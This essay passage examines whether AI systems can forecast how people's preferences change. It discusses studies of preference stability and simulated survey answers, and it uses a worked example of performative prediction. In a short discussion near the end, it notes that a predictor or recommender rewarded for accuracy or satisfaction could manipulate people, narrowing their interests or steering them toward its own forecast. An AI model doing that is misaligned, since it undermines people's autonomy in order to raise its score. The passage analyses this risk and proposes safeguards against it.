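Developers often assume they can record a person's preferences once and then keep acting on that record. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how long such a record stays accurate. They asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how many years of life a transplant would give them. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, and the analysis covers the 404 who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

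Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice was hard. Some of this must be wavering rather than a change of view, because the pairs recurred within sessions as well as between them. Keswani and colleagues' measure of stability doesn't distinguish the two. If someone saw a pair ten times and chose patient A eight times, her stability for that pair is 0.8, whether she wavered throughout or changed her mind for good in the last session.

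They then trained a small neural network on each participant's answers. The network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable. When they trained it on one session and tested it on later ones, its predictions for the least stable group got significantly worse with time in three of the four comparisons. A record of what these people wanted therefore became outdated within days.

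Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what they really cared about. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should probably ignore a change caused by fatigue but respect one that came from thinking harder. They couldn't tell the cause from the choices alone, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons. Their participants were laypeople judging imaginary strangers, so the study is better evidence about the difficulty of measuring preferences than about how people's attitudes to their own lives change.

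In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) used a language model to simulate 1,052 real people. They interviewed each person for about two hours, then gave the model the transcript and had it answer survey questions as that person would. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. If a woman repeated 80 of her 100 original answers, a simulation that matched 68 of the original 100 would score 68/80, or 85 per cent.

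This is an impressive result about the answers people give now. But the woman's 20 changed answers count in the score as a limit on how predictable she is, and the score doesn't test whether the model could have predicted which answers would change. Keswani and colleagues' test is closer to what Mira needs, because it compares a model with people's later answers. But their model didn't forecast any change. It was built on the assumption that people would go on choosing as they had, and the researchers measured how quickly that assumption failed. Neither test shows that a machine can predict how a person's attitudes would change if she took one option rather than another.

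A convincing test would have to score the changes separately. Suppose that 10 people out of 100 will change their minds about farming. A program that predicts no changes is right about 90 people, but it identifies none of the 10 who change. A second program predicts that 15 people will change, and is right about 6 of them. It misses 4 who change and wrongly picks 9 who don't, so it is right about 87 people overall. The first program has the higher overall accuracy, but only the second would be any use to Mira.

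The program would also have to predict each person's attitudes under every option before that person chose. Researchers could then assign the options by lottery, as far as people would agree to it, and check whether the people predicted to change most did. Even this would test the predictions only for groups of similar people. If the program predicted that Mira would rate the farm 8 and the city 6, at most one of those numbers could be checked against her own experience.

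### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

A system that predicts Mira's attitudes may also influence them. It might tell her its forecast, recommend reading about farming or advise her after she moves. If she comes to love the farm, the forecast was correct, but she might not have loved it without the system's influence. Machine learning researchers call a forecast that affects its own outcome a performative prediction.

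Levitt's coin affected participants' decisions about jobs and marriages, even though they knew it contained no information about anyone. A forecast from a system that seems to know Mira well could have a much stronger effect.

Suppose a system announces that some proportion, p, of the people who move will be glad, and that people are more likely to be glad if they expect to be. Let the share who turn out to be glad be 0.3 + 0.5p. If the system announces 20 per cent, 40 per cent will be glad. Its developers see that the forecast was too low and raise it to 40 per cent, and then 50 per cent are glad. They raise it to 50 per cent, and 55 per cent are glad. The forecast eventually settles at 60 per cent, where 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and from then on it is accurate. But only 30 per cent would have been glad if the system had announced that nobody would be, so its announcements are responsible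 for half of the gladness it reports.

Opposite forecasts about the same person could each come true. If the system tells Mira that she will love the farm, she may sell her flat, throw herself into the work and come to love it. If it tells her that she will hate the farm, she may keep the flat, compare every wet morning with the life she left and go back after a year. A record of accurate forecasts would not reveal this, because the system would have been right in either case. And if developers reward a system for people's later satisfaction, as in the cases that Carroll and colleagues describe, the reward encourages it to bring about whichever predicted outcome would satisfy people more.

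Developers could measure the effect of telling people a forecast by withholding it from some of them. They would need to wait until people had committed to moving, because otherwise the forecast would also affect who moved. Suppose a random half of these people hear that they will probably love living in the country. If 80 per cent of them are glad a year later, compared with 55 per cent of the others, hearing the forecast raised the share who are glad by about 25 percentage points. The developers could test the system's later advice in the same way, by switching off its recommendations about country life for another random group.

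Separating the system that predicts from the system that advises would also help. Even a predictor rewarded only for accuracy can, if it can influence people, become more accurate by making them easier to predict. A recommender could do this by narrowing someone's interests until she always clicked on the same things. The predictor should therefore have no contact with the people whose attitudes it predicts, and its developers should train it, as far as possible, on data from people whom the advising system has not influenced.

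The developers should also record in advance exactly what they are predicting, including the question, when it will be asked and how easily the person could reverse her choice. Otherwise they could report whichever month made the forecast look best. Someone other than the developers should ask the question, since a customer may, out of politeness, tell a friendly assistant that she is happy.

Finally, the system could give Mira a forecast for every entry in her grid instead of telling her only that she will be glad she moved. She would then know how she is likely to feel about each life while living the other, how similar people fared when a lottery chose for them, and how much of their gladness came from being told to expect it.
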